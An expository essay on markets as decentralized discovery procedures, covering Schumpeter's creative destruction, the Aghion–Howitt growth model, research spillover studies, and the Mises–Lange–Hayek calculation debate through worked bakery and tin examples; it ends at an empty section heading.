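# Markets as Decentralized Discovery Procedures

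## What it means to say that a market discovers something

In a market, buyers and sellers trade at prices that each of them can accept or refuse. Textbooks usually present markets as a way of sharing out scarce goods, but another tradition in economics, which goes back to the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter in the early twentieth century, focuses on what people find out by competing. On this view, many people and firms, each knowing little, try different things. Attempts that make money continue and are copied, while those that lose money stop. Friedrich Hayek (2002) described competition as a way of uncovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture.

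To say that a market discovers something means that the people who trade in it come to act on facts that none of them ever collected, and sometimes to use products that none of them had imagined. The market itself has no mind and cannot find things out the way a scientist does.

### A town with several bakers

Suppose a town has several bakers. One sells a plain white loaf cheaply, another charges more for a dark rye, and a newcomer tries an olive bread that nobody has asked for. None of them knows how many people would like rye or what they would pay for it. The customers know their own tastes and budgets but have no reason to write them down. Economists call such facts about local circumstances, skills and wants "dispersed knowledge", meaning that each person knows only some of them.

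Each baker sets a price, then makes a profit if takings exceed all costs or a loss if they fall short. Economists include in these costs the income that the owner's money could have earned elsewhere. A bakery that just covers these costs makes "normal profit", so its owner has no reason to leave the trade and an outsider has no reason to join it.

CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, describes a city where 50 bakeries sell the same baguette. One owner makes 120 baguettes a day at an average cost of €1.75 and sells them at €2, earning €0.25 on each, or €30 a day. With more equipment, the bakery could make 200 a day at an average cost of €1.71. If the price stayed at €2, the daily profit would nearly double, to €58. But other owners can make the same calculation and expand, and new bakeries can open if the costs of entry (premises, equipment, finding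 staff) are not too high. As output rises, the price falls to €1.74. The owner who expanded now earns three cents on each of 200 baguettes, or €6 a day. An owner who did not expand still has costs of €1.75, so loses a cent on every baguette and must find a cheaper way to work or eventually close, which economists call exit.

Every owner acted sensibly, but they all ended up with less profit than before, and the gain went to their customers. Nobody had to tell the customers that bread had become cheaper to make. A shopper who knows nothing about ovens sees the lower price and buys bread instead of potatoes. An earlier edition of CORE Econ notes that the interaction of sometimes millions of people produces this message without a sender.

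The baguettes in this city are all alike, so the owners only have to find out how many to bake. In the town where the breads differ, the bakers also learn from one another what to bake. If the rye sells out every morning while the olive bread goes stale, the newcomer will probably drop the olives, and the seller of white loaves may copy the rye. *Competition as a Test of Hypotheses* (Kerber and Saam, 2001) treats each product as a hypothesis about what customers want, which customers test by buying it or leaving it on the shelf. Profits and losses give the bakers information about which hypotheses did better, and also a motive to act, since a baker who is losing money has to change something.

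The test is rough. Customers can misjudge a bread they have never eaten, and a good recipe may be hard to copy. The test also faces what Kerber and Saam call the bundle problem. A baker's accounts give one figure for the whole business, including the recipe, opening hours, location and service. A baker who earns well may not know which of these was responsible, and a rival who copies the rye may have copied the wrong thing.

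Kerber and Saam also built a computer simulation of the process. In each of 100 rounds, the firms made random changes to their ways of working, and then all imitated the firm that had done best. Knowledge grew faster when there were more independent firms, though the result depended considerably on how easily the others could imitate the leader. This is not very surprising, since the best of twenty attempts will usually beat the best of two, but the simulation makes precise the intuition that a town with many bakers learns more than a town with one.

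### Allocation and innovation

The word "discovery" covers two different achievements in the bakers' town, and discussions of markets often run them together.

Allocation means deciding who makes and who gets each of the goods that already exist or are known. Rye bread is an old product, but bakers still find out how many people nearby want it at a given price and who can bake it most cheaply. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, calls this "situational" knowledge, which concerns which plans people can carry out under present conditions of scarcity and which they must give up.

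A second example from CORE Econ, a market for cakes, shows why finding such facts is a real task. A firm that bakes *q* cakes a day has costs of 50 + 0.18*q*², and customers buy *Q* cakes a day in total when the price is 12 − 0.006*Q*. Each firm expands until the price equals the cost of making one more cake, which is 0.36*q*. With 20 firms, the price settles at 9, and each firm sells 25 cakes a day and makes a profit of 62.5. This profit attracts new firms, and the price falls until firms only cover their costs. Revenue then equals costs, so 0.36*q*² = 50 + 0.18*q*², which gives a *q* of about 16.7 and a price of 6. At that price customers buy 1,000 cakes a day, which leaves room for 60 firms.

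A student can work all of this out on paper only because the book gives the two equations. Nobody in a real town has them. Costs depend on the practices of dozens of kitchens, including some that have not opened yet, and demand depends on what people would do at prices they have never faced. The argument for competition as a means of allocation is that bakers and customers can get close to 60 firms and a price of 6 without either equation, by responding to the profits and prices they see.

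Innovation is bringing a new product, method or form of organisation into use. Selling the first gluten-free loaf took more than finding customers for an existing product, because somebody had to think of the loaf and work out how to make it hold together. Witt calls the result new technological knowledge. Buchanan and Vanberg similarly distinguish "reactive" from "creative" choice, and they complain that orthodox economics has dealt almost exclusively with reactive choice.

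Allocation and innovation also have opposite effects on profits. In Witt's account, competition over price and cost wears profits down, as it did with the baguettes. People used to earning a profit then look for ways to restore it, and a successful new product gives them a margin until others copy it. The new product can also ruin competitors who did nothing wrong, and because it is new, nobody can foresee all its side effects on health or the environment. Witt therefore regards the results of innovation as less clearly welcome than those of price competition, although he suspects that innovation may matter more in the long run.

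Evidence that a market allocates resources well is therefore not evidence that it innovates, or vice versa. Bakers who priced the same twelve loaves perfectly for a century would have nothing left to learn about allocation, but they would not have innovated.

### What the participants know and want

The equations above assume a baker who always finds the most profitable quantity. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon examined what such perfect choice would require. The chooser would need to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and, under uncertainty, know how likely each outcome was. Simon found no evidence that people do or could perform these computations in situations that are at all complex.

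Simon's own account starts from what people can manage. A person selling a house may receive one offer at a time and have to answer it before the next arrives. The seller therefore sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this "satisficing", or stopping at the first option that is good enough. It can greatly reduce the effort of searching. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but by looking only for clearly won positions, he could reduce the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

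A bounded actor here is a person, firm or program with limited information, time and computing power. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) mentions the limited computational powers of "men and computers" together.

A bounded actor can still be goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome, as the house seller does. In organisations, however, people may act on a goal other than the one they would name. Simon recalled a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in the 1930s, where two agencies appeared to agree about the aims of the recreation programme but quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervised play. Neither could measure what an extra dollar would do for the common aim, so each fell back on a goal closer to its own work. The public works administrator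 saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

A bakery's owner might care about profit, craft or keeping a nephew employed, but whatever the motive, the bakery stays open if it covers its costs. Simon noted that an organisation needs positive profits to survive, and that this is a weaker condition than maximum profits.

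### Variation, selection and retention

A good fit can come about without anybody aiming at it. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, give the example of gravel on a road, which tends to end up along the edges. No stone has any bias towards the edge, but passing tyres disturb the stones that lie anywhere else, while those at the edge stay where they are. Explaining something by its purpose, they argue, requires an agent that can have purposes, but explaining it by variation and selection does not.

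Darwin's theory of evolution is the best-known explanation of this type. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues argue in *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (2008) that its core principles also apply to business firms and other institutions, whether or not the members of the population have intentions. These principles require variation, selection and retention. Variation means that the members differ and that something renews the differences. Selection means that some members last longer or have more copies than others because of how they differ. Retention means that what worked is kept and passed on, through genes in living things and through habits and routines in firms. A routine is a settled way of doing something that persists and that others can copy. In the bakers' town, the different breads are the variation, profit and loss are the means of selection, and the recipes and working habits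 that survive from one year to the next are what the town retains. This process is called market selection when firms, products or programs grow, shrink or disappear according to profit and loss.

Aldrich and colleagues do not mean that firms resemble animals in detail. Unlike genetic changes, new business practices come from planning and imitation, and this difference has led to a dispute about how much selection explains in human affairs. Suppose two bakers each sell 100 loaves a day, one at a cost of €1.50 a loaf and the other at €1.90, so that the average loaf costs €1.70. If customers move until the lower-cost baker sells 150 loaves and the higher-cost baker sells 50, the average cost falls to €1.60, although neither baker has learned anything. The average also falls to €1.60 if sales stay the same and the higher-cost baker copies enough of the other's method to cut the cost of a loaf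 to €1.70.

According to Aldrich and colleagues, Witt holds that the spread of new ideas, rather than selection, drives cultural change. They reply that he may be right, but that only empirical research can settle the question. The answer affects what we must assume about the bakers. When the customers move, the bakers need only carry on as before, whereas copying requires a baker to notice a rival's success, want to match it and have the skill to do so.

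Selection and imitation also use up the variety they depend on. Once every baker makes the same rye in the same way, customers have nothing to choose between, and improvement stops until somebody tries something else. Too much variation is also a problem, because bakers who changed every recipe every week would retain nothing. Bickhard and Campbell observe the same tension in crystal growth, where too much heat prevents any pattern from lasting and too little prevents a new one from forming.

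### Processes with no fixed end

Some processes of variation and selection settle down, as the market for cakes did at 60 firms, but others may not. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a process as open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from, with no fixed end point. A baker who chose ingredients by rolling dice would keep making new loaves, but customers could learn nothing from Monday's loaf about Tuesday's. A baker with a single recipe would be easy to learn about but would soon offer nothing new. Whether a process is open-ended depends on the observer, because bread that is new to a child may be familiar to a miller, and the paper leaves open whether all reasonable observers would agree.

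Kerber and Saam describe competition as a never-ending, open process, arguing that nobody can predict what creative people will invent. But unpredictability doesn't seem enough to keep the process going. It can still stop, for instance if trying something new costs more than it earns before rivals copy it.

The bakers in all these examples want something and understand at least part of their trade. They may not need to, since a bakery can survive without maximising anything, and customers can shift towards the cheaper baker without either baker learning. How much purpose and intelligence do market participants need for their trading to produce good allocation, and how much do they need for it to produce innovation?

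Some of the competitors are now artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which companies sell for work such as writing and programming. Customers pay for the work, but they receive the whole system, including its other dispositions. What does selection by profit and loss favour among these systems?

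## Schumpeter and creative destruction, from 1911

Schumpeter thought that people need very little foresight to run an established business and a great deal to bring something new into use. He developed this contrast in a German book that appeared in 1911, although the imprint gives the year as 1912, as Kurz (2012) notes in *Schumpeter's New Combinations*. The 1934 English translation, *The Theory of Economic Development*, is based on a heavily revised second edition.

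### The entrepreneur

Schumpeter starts from an imaginary economy, the "circular flow", in which nothing new happens. Farmers, craftsmen and merchants do roughly what they did the year before, adjusting a little when a harvest fails or a price moves. They act sensibly without much thought because long experience has taught them what works. He remarks that a peasant sells a calf as cunningly as a member of the stock exchange sells shares, yet may farm by methods that have not changed for centuries. Schumpeter concludes that choosing well among familiar methods is a different ability from adopting an unfamiliar one.

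In the circular flow, sales just cover costs. A surplus appears only when somebody carries out a "new combination", that is, puts existing labour and materials to a different use. Schumpeter lists five kinds: a new or better good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials, and a new organisation of an industry, such as setting up a monopoly or breaking one. This is close to what economists now mean by innovation, except that Schumpeter counts only changes too large to reach by small adjustments. Adding more mail coaches, he notes, will never produce a railway. The owners of coaches generally don't build the railways either, because new firms usually start beside the old ones and draw workers and materials away from them.

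The entrepreneur is the person who carries out the new combination, and is an entrepreneur only while doing so. A founder who settles down to run the firm as other people run theirs has become a manager. An entrepreneur need not be an inventor. Schumpeter thought that new possibilities were always abundant and often widely known, but that few people had the will to act on them. The financial risk falls on whoever puts up the money, not on the entrepreneur as such.

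An entrepreneur usually has to borrow from a bank, because they must outbid existing firms for workers and materials before they have anything to sell. Banks create new purchasing power when they lend, and Schumpeter says the banker is the only person the entrepreneur has to convince. Bankers therefore judge new products before customers do, and nobody learns what customers would have thought of the ones bankers turned down.

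Schumpeter gives three reasons why so few people innovate. Outside their routine, people lack the facts they normally rely on and have to guess. They also have to overcome their own habits, which save effort because they require no thought. Finally, other people resist, including the firms under threat, the partners whose help the entrepreneur needs and the customers who like things as they are. He compares the ability to overcome these difficulties to the ability to sing, which almost everyone has to some degree but very few have at Caruso's level.

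He also doubted that entrepreneurs mainly want the things that money buys, since many work until their strength gives out and have no time to enjoy their wealth. He suggested three other motives: the wish to found a private kingdom, the wish to win, and the pleasure of making things happen. Only the first, in his view, depends on private property. But he added that none of his economic results rests on this psychology. His theory requires that some people depart from routine on purpose, but it doesn't matter much why they do it.

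As with the bakers who expanded, the profit lasts only until others do the same. The first merchant to sell glass beads in a distant country can charge a price that has little to do with their cost until other merchants arrive. Schumpeter describes entrepreneurs as leaders against their own will, because they show competitors the way.

### Competition from new products

*Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) contains Schumpeter's best-known phrase, "creative destruction". It means growth in which new products and methods displace old ones and the firms that depend on them. In two chapters from the third edition, available online as *Creative Destruction* (1950), Schumpeter complains that economists ask how capitalism administers existing structures, when they should ask how it creates and destroys them.

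He gives the example of small shops in one neighbourhood. If more shops of the same kind open, each one sells less, and the owners may tacitly agree to raise their prices, so that customers end up worse off. An economist who looked no further would conclude that competition had failed. But the competition that matters to these shopkeepers comes from the department store, the chain store, the mail-order house and the supermarket. Schumpeter thought this kind of competition as much more effective than price-cutting as a bombardment is than forcing a door. It can also work before it arrives, since a business owner who fears a new rival may behave well even when alone in the field. (He made an exception for the small shopkeepers themselves, who could never match a chain's costs however frightened they were.)

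Schumpeter therefore concluded that perfect competition, in which anyone can enter any trade at once, is good for allocation but may make innovation impossible, a view many economists disliked. If every baker in the town could copy the olive loaf on the morning it first appeared, the baker who had spent a month getting the recipe right would never recover the cost, and so might not have bothered. Patents, secrecy and temporarily high prices give the innovator time, and Schumpeter compared them to the brakes that allow a motorist to drive faster. The rare firm that earns far more than it needed also tempts others to try. He claimed that about half of American business corporations in the prosperous 1920s ran at a loss, broke even, or earned so little that no one would have made the effort had they foreseen the result.

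The argument has limits, some of which Schumpeter stated himself. A cartel that improves nothing just raises prices, and he accepted that an economy full of cartels might stop progress. He thought sensible regulation was possible but difficult. His evidence is also thin. He describes how car makers crowded into the American market after about 1916, most had gone by 1925, and the three survivors made over 80 per cent of sales while continuing to improve their cars. He wrote that it was "not obvious" that perfect competition would have produced better or cheaper ones. That is true, but he had no second car industry to compare, so it was also unclear that perfect competition would have failed to do so.

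By 1942 the innovator in Schumpeter's account was often a large company. He observed that a modern firm sets up a research department as soon as it can afford one, and that the department's staff know their living depends on devising improvements. He concluded that large firms had become the most powerful engine of economic progress.

### Growth through replacement

Schumpeter's idea remained largely a description for fifty years, as VoxEU (2025) recounts. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned it into a mathematical model, which they submitted to *Econometrica* in 1987 and published there in 1992. In October 2025 they won half of that year's Nobel prize in economics for their theory of sustained growth through creative destruction. The other half went to the historian Joel Mokyr.

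In the model, one firm at a time owns the best version of a product that other producers use. Meanwhile, *n* people do research in the hope of finding a better one. Each innovation multiplies the productivity of the economy by γ (gamma). Nobody knows when the next one will come, but on average there are λ*n* of them a year, where λ (lambda) measures how productive a researcher is. The average growth rate is then

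growth = λ*n* × ln(γ).

If γ is 1.2 and λ*n* is 0.1, an innovation that raises productivity by a fifth arrives once every ten years on average, though any given decade could have three or none. Growth is 0.1 × ln(1.2), or about 1.8 per cent a year. The logarithm converts the jumps into an equivalent steady rate, which also raises productivity by about a fifth over ten years.

A firm considering research needs to know what an innovation would be worth to it. Call this value *V*, and suppose that the owner earns a profit of π a year until somebody invents something better. An owner who sold the innovation for *V* and put the money in the bank would earn interest of *rV* a year. Keeping it should pay as much on average. The owner who keeps it receives π but runs a risk of λ*n* a year of losing everything, so *rV* = π − λ*nV*, which gives

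*V* = π / (*r* + λ*n*).

With a profit of 10 and interest at 5 per cent, *V* is 10/0.15, or about 67. If the profit were certain to last for ever, the innovation would be worth 10/0.05, or 200, so the prospect of a successor removes two thirds of its value. If successors came once a year on average, the innovation would be worth less than a single year's profit. Successors to leading AI models now arrive at least that often.

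The prospect of being displaced by later innovations discourages research, but this effect weakens as research declines, so innovation need not die out. Suppose that each researcher adds 0.01 to the yearly chance of an innovation, so that ten produce a rate of 0.1. (This ignores the fact that each product in the model earns somewhat more than the last.) If firms expect ten researchers, an innovation is worth 67, and hiring one more researcher is worth 0.67 a year. If they expected twenty, an innovation would be worth only 40 and a researcher 0.40. If they expected none, an innovation would be worth 200 and a researcher 2. So if a researcher costs 0.67 a year, further hiring is unprofitable above ten researchers and profitable below ten, and the number settles at ten. Growth then continues for as long as these conditions hold, although every innovator expects to be displaced eventually.

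The firms in this model know the odds, calculate what an innovation is worth and stop doing research when the expected gain no longer justifies the expense. Schumpeter's entrepreneurs, by contrast, enjoy the fight and chase rare fortunes through ventures that mostly fail. If he was right about them, there would be more research than the formula predicts.

### What innovators keep

The innovation is worth 67 to its owner. Its value to society as a whole can be larger or smaller, and the model shows why.

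Part of the owner's gain is a rival's loss. In the example, the previous product earned 10/1.2, or about 8.3 a year, and at the same risk of displacement its owner valued it at about 56. When the new product appears, the old owner loses that 56 and the new one gains 67, so together they are only 11 better off. Economists call this business stealing. It also explains why the existing owner does no research in the simplest version of the model. An outsider who innovates gains 67, whereas the owner would mostly be replacing a profit it already had.

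Other people, meanwhile, benefit in ways the innovator can't charge for. Buyers usually pay less than a better product is worth to them, and imitators learn from it. Most importantly, the next innovator starts from the improved product, so the gain of a fifth remains in the economy after the firm that produced it has lost its market. Because these effects work in opposite directions, Aghion and Howitt concluded that a market may do too little research or too much, depending on which effect is larger.

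In his 2004 working paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit from better technology innovators keep. He looked at how far falling costs widened profit margins instead of lowering prices. Using figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators initially capture about 7 per cent of the benefit and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year, so roughly half of it is gone after three years. Over the whole life of an innovation, they keep around 2.2 per cent. In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found the share to be minuscule.

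In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on American firms to separate what innovators give to others from what they take, which Nordhaus did not try to do. A rival's research can help a firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers, so they measured two kinds of closeness. Firms that patent in the same fields are close in technology, and firms that sell in the same industries are close in the market. A computer maker and a chip maker may draw on much the same science without selling to the same customers, so research by one is likely to help the other. To make sure that research was the cause, the economists used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons unrelated to how promising their ideas are.

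They found both effects, but the spread of technology was much larger. The return to society on research spending was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Small firms produced lower social returns than large ones because more of them worked in technical niches, where few others could use what they learned. This gives some support to Schumpeter's argument for large firms, though it concerns the benefits of research to others, not whether large firms make better products. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the study by fifteen years, to 2015, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*. Spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four.

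Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent and the quarter or a third found by Bloom and his colleagues measure different things. Nordhaus compares firms' profits above a normal return on investment with the benefits of all technical progress, including progress that no firm paid for. Bloom and his colleagues compare the firm's return on a little more research spending with society's return, before subtracting the cost of the research. Both results suggest that firms, left alone, do too little research.

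In Kerber and Saam's test of hypotheses, a firm can't tell from its profits how valuable a discovery was, because most of the value goes to others and some of the profit may come from business taken from a rival.

### How much competition, and how much destruction

Schumpeter's claim that too much competition can reduce innovation is testable, and economists have debated it for decades. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues proposed that competition encourages innovation in some industries and discourages it in others.

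In a simple model of an industry with two firms, a firm that is technically ahead earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns 4 when competition is gentle but only 1 when it is fierce. Fiercer competition therefore raises the gain from pulling ahead of a level rival from 6 to 9, but lowers the gain from catching up from 4 to 1. This encourages level firms to innovate to escape competition, but discourages firms that have fallen behind, which was Schumpeter's worry.

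The balance between the two effects depends on how strong competition is. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so most industries stay level and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, so most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore follows an inverted U, first rising with competition and then falling.

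The economists tested this on 311 British companies listed on the stock market between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. They found the inverted U, and it was steeper in industries where firms had similar levels of technology, as the theory predicts. But innovation by rivals may also thin margins, so the economists looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations and the opening of the European single market.

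Other researchers have not always found the same shape. Aamir Hashmi repeated the study with American data in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship, with no rising part. He suggested that American rivals may be further apart technically, so discouragement is the stronger effect there. That would be consistent with the theory, but it would also mean that nobody can tell whether an industry has too much or too little competition without knowing how close its firms are technically.

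A second test concerns how much growth involves destruction. In the simplest model, all growth comes from outsiders who displace existing firms. *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) estimates how much American growth between 1983 and 2013 came about this way. Because nobody records innovations by type, the paper infers them from changes in employment. A firm that takes over a rival's market should grow suddenly while the rival shrinks suddenly, whereas a firm that improves its own product should grow more gradually. Large jumps and collapses in employment were rarer than they would be if displacement were the main source of growth, and young firms employed too few people to account for much of the growth. The paper concludes that most growth came from existing firms, and that firms improving their own products contributed more than firms displacing other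 firms' products.

This counts against the simplest version of the model and against Schumpeter's 1911 view that new firms usually did the innovating. It counts less against his 1942 view. An established firm may improve its product because it fears that someone else will, and if the improvement works, no displacement appears in the employment figures. The study measures how often firms displaced one another, so it can't show how much growth depended on the fear of displacement. It also infers innovation from job changes, which can have other causes.

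### Whether innovation can become routine

If established firms do most of the innovating, they may no longer need Schumpeter's rare entrepreneur. Schumpeter came to expect this. In an essay quoted in Essential Scholars' *Essential Joseph Schumpeter* (2022), he describes innovation inside large companies that follows from the advice of specialists, so that progress becomes "automated" and depends less and less on individual leaders.

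Langlois (2026) shows that Schumpeter did not change his mind about entrepreneurs and corporations, although many writers have contrasted an early Schumpeter who admired entrepreneurs with a late one who admired corporations. The 1934 translation already contains the argument that entrepreneurs will matter less as people learn to calculate what they once had to guess, just as military commanders had come to matter less. Langlois argues that Schumpeter held this view by the early 1920s, well before he could watch American corporations from Harvard.

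Langlois thinks the prediction itself was wrong. Schumpeter believed that science would replace the practical knowledge people pick up on the spot. His example was infection, since for centuries people failed to connect epidemics with their own habits, although the facts pointed that way. Trial and error did not correct them, and scientists had to explain the link. Langlois accepts the example but denies that it generalises, because a firm can't learn from a chemist what customers will want or which available techniques would be worth combining. He grants that corporate laboratories have produced many important ideas and a few innovations, but insists that ideas and innovations are different. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose work influenced Langlois, later built a formal model of firms that search for new methods by routine.

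The job data can't settle this, because a firm that improves its own product may be following a procedure or taking a gamble. Mokyr's history offers a third possibility. The India Forum's *Innovation as Destiny* explains that he traces lasting growth to combining knowledge of why things work with knowledge of how to make them work. If each kind improves the other, better science gives people with practical knowledge more to try, and someone still has to decide which attempts are worth making.

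## The planning debate and dispersed knowledge, from 1920

To decide which attempts are worth making, people have to compare each one's cost with its benefit. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in an essay that nobody could do this in a society without markets for steel, machinery and land. The Bolsheviks were then winning the Russian civil war, and socialists such as Otto Neurath had just proposed planning peacetime production in physical quantities, as Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) recount in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*. Mises's essay opened the socialist calculation debate, about whether a state that owned all the factories and mines could use them as well as many separate owners do.

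### Costs without prices

In the essay, which appears in English in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader*, Mises accepted that a socialist government could decide what people should consume. Officials would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and they could decide whether they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil. He saw the difficulty in capital goods, which people use to make other goods. A farmer living alone can judge whether to spend more time hunting or tending pasture, because few steps separate the work from the meal. Steel passes through many factories before anyone uses the final product, and it has thousands of competing uses.

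Mises asked how planners would decide whether to build a railway, and along which route. Suppose a tunnel would save 40,000 hours of labour but take 1,000 more tonnes of steel than a line around the hill. If an hour costs €30 and a tonne €800, the tunnel saves €1.2 million in wages and adds €800,000 for steel, so it is worth digging, but at €1,500 a tonne it would not be. The price of steel reflects what shipyards and builders would pay for the same tonnes, and therefore roughly what they lose if the railway takes them. If one owner holds all the steel, nobody buys or sells it, so no such price forms and the planners can only compare hours with tonnes.

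He allowed two exceptions. An economy in which nothing ever changed could, in theory, go on repeating the pattern it inherited from the market. And a state-owned company surrounded by private ones can calculate well enough, because it can use their prices and copy their improvements. He also admitted that calculating in money leaves things out. The profit calculation for a waterworks, for example, omits the beauty of the waterfall it spoils, except for the income lost when tourists stop coming.

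Mises concluded that socialism would abolish rational economic life altogether, which is more than he had shown. The railway planners would still know that steel was scarce and could make rough estimates, and he offered no evidence of how inaccurate those estimates would be.

### A board that finds prices by trial and error

Before Mises wrote, the Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that an efficient socialist economy would have to satisfy the same simultaneous equations as a competitive market. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins later objected that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board would not need to solve them. It could start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything left over, and repeat this until supply matched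 demand.

Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, describes the scheme that grew out of this, credited to both Lange and the economist Abba Lerner. Households choose their jobs and spend their wages as they like. The state owns the firms and tells each one to produce until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for.

CORE Econ's example of a cake market with 20 bakeries shows how the board would set a price. If the board announces a price of 6, the bakeries make 333 cakes and customers want 1,000, so it raises the price. At 10, the bakeries make 556 and customers want 333, so it lowers the price. At 9, both figures are 500. The board has found the market price by noticing whether shelves were empty or full, without seeing the bakeries' costs or the customers' tastes. It would still have to decide whether to open more bakeries, whereas in a market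 profits would prompt outsiders to open them.

Mises took the return of competition to socialist plans as an admission of defeat, according to *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014). Most prominent economists of the early post-war years thought Lange had won. In the 1980s the economist Don Lavoie and others argued that the two sides had been discussing different problems. Lange had shown how a board could reach the right prices while tastes and techniques stayed the same. Mises had conceded something close to that in 1920, and was asking how planners would cope when tastes and techniques kept changing.

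Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange received a sharp rejoinder from Hayek in the summer of 1940 and promised to reply that autumn, but took a quarter of a century to do so. In 1945 Lange declined to revise his study for a second edition because his views had moved too far from it. Kowalik thinks he had come to favour a mixed economy with ordinary markets.

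Lange eventually answered in *The Computer and the Market* (1967): "so what's the trouble?" He argued that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as one of the oldest devices for solving simultaneous equations, but a poor one, since it works slowly, may overshoot, and makes some people richer and others poorer in the process. He granted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. He also thought that current prices were a bad guide to long-term investment because investment changes the conditions that prices reflect, as when the television industry created demand for television sets.

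The remark about television also points to a problem with Lange's proposal. He suggested that planners choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and compute the future prices that would go with it. But they would have to know which techniques and products would be available in the future, and nobody in 1920 could have known to include television.

Computers have since made large systems of equations much easier to solve. Cottrell and Cockshott argued in 1993 that computers were already good enough to plan an economy, if planners measured costs in hours of labour and adjusted output to what consumers bought. Lavoie objects that planners could not write the equations down in the first place, because nobody has the numbers that belong in them.

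### What no single mind knows

Economists say that a market is in equilibrium when nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), a lecture reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), Hayek took this to mean that people's plans fit together. If brickmakers, plumbers and families saving for a home are all preparing for the same number of houses, everyone may be able to carry on as intended. If they are preparing for different numbers, somebody will have to change their plans whatever happens.

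Economists usually explained the fit by assuming a perfect market, in which everyone knows whatever matters to them. Hayek objected that this assumes the answer. He asked how people who each hold a few fragments of knowledge come to act as though someone had combined the fragments, a problem he called the division of knowledge.

Hayek admitted that his own answer was incomplete. People learn the facts they are bound to run into while carrying out their plans, so a builder who counts on bricks that nobody has made will find out. But he may never hear of a cheaper brick two towns away that would lead him to change suppliers. A market can therefore settle into a state where everyone's plans fit together but useful facts go unused because nobody came across them. Hayek thought that a good outcome also requires some overlap in what people know, so that, for example, the people who use a material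 for one purpose know of another purpose it could serve.

Hayek (1945) turned this into an argument against central planning eight years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about temporary opportunities. Such facts can't reach a planning office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important. In the bakers' town, an official who knew the total output of bread would not know that the rye on one street sells out by nine.

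Hayek also criticized Schumpeter, who had written in 1942 that consumers, by valuing the products they buy, automatically value the machines and materials that go into them. Hayek replied that Schumpeter had assumed knowledge that nobody has, because his conclusion holds only for somebody who already knows how scarce each material is and what else people could make with it.

### The scarcity of tin

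If decisions must be left to the people on the spot, those people still need to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek's example of tin shows how little they may need to know.

Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for it. The few people who know the cause, such as customers of a closed mine or makers of the new product, offer more for tin from elsewhere, and its price rises from €20 to €30 a kilo.

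A cannery that uses 2 grams of tin on each can now pays 6 cents a can for it instead of 4. The manager learns only that tin costs more. If a lacquered can used to cost 1 cent more than a tinned one, it is now 1 cent cheaper, and the cannery switches. An electronics firm uses the same 2 grams in solder. Switching to its best substitute would add 5 cents, so it pays the extra 2 cents and keeps buying tin. The tin the cannery gives up is then available to the users who would find it hardest to replace, although nobody has listed and ranked the uses.

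The change spreads to people who never buy tin. Lacquer makers receive more orders, and the price of lacquer may rise. A furniture maker who finds lacquer more expensive might use wax, without connecting the price to cans or a mine. In Hayek's account, none of these people needs to know what happened to the tin, where, who else uses it or how much others have saved. They do need to know their own business well, including what they could use instead and what it would cost, and to care about the difference.

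Hayek thought it significant that the cause of the scarcity does not matter, and this holds for a cannery deciding what to buy this week. But a cannery deciding whether to spend a million euros on lacquering machines would want to know whether a strike has shut the mine for a month or the ore has run out, and today's price does not reveal which. Lange's complaint about prices and investment applies here. Prices also reflect only what somebody pays for, so smoke from the smelter affects the price of tin only if the smelter has to pay for the damage.

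Hayek claimed that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to, but not that the adjustment would be perfect. He offered no measurements to support this, though economists later tested how prices form in laboratory markets.

### How many numbers the traders must exchange

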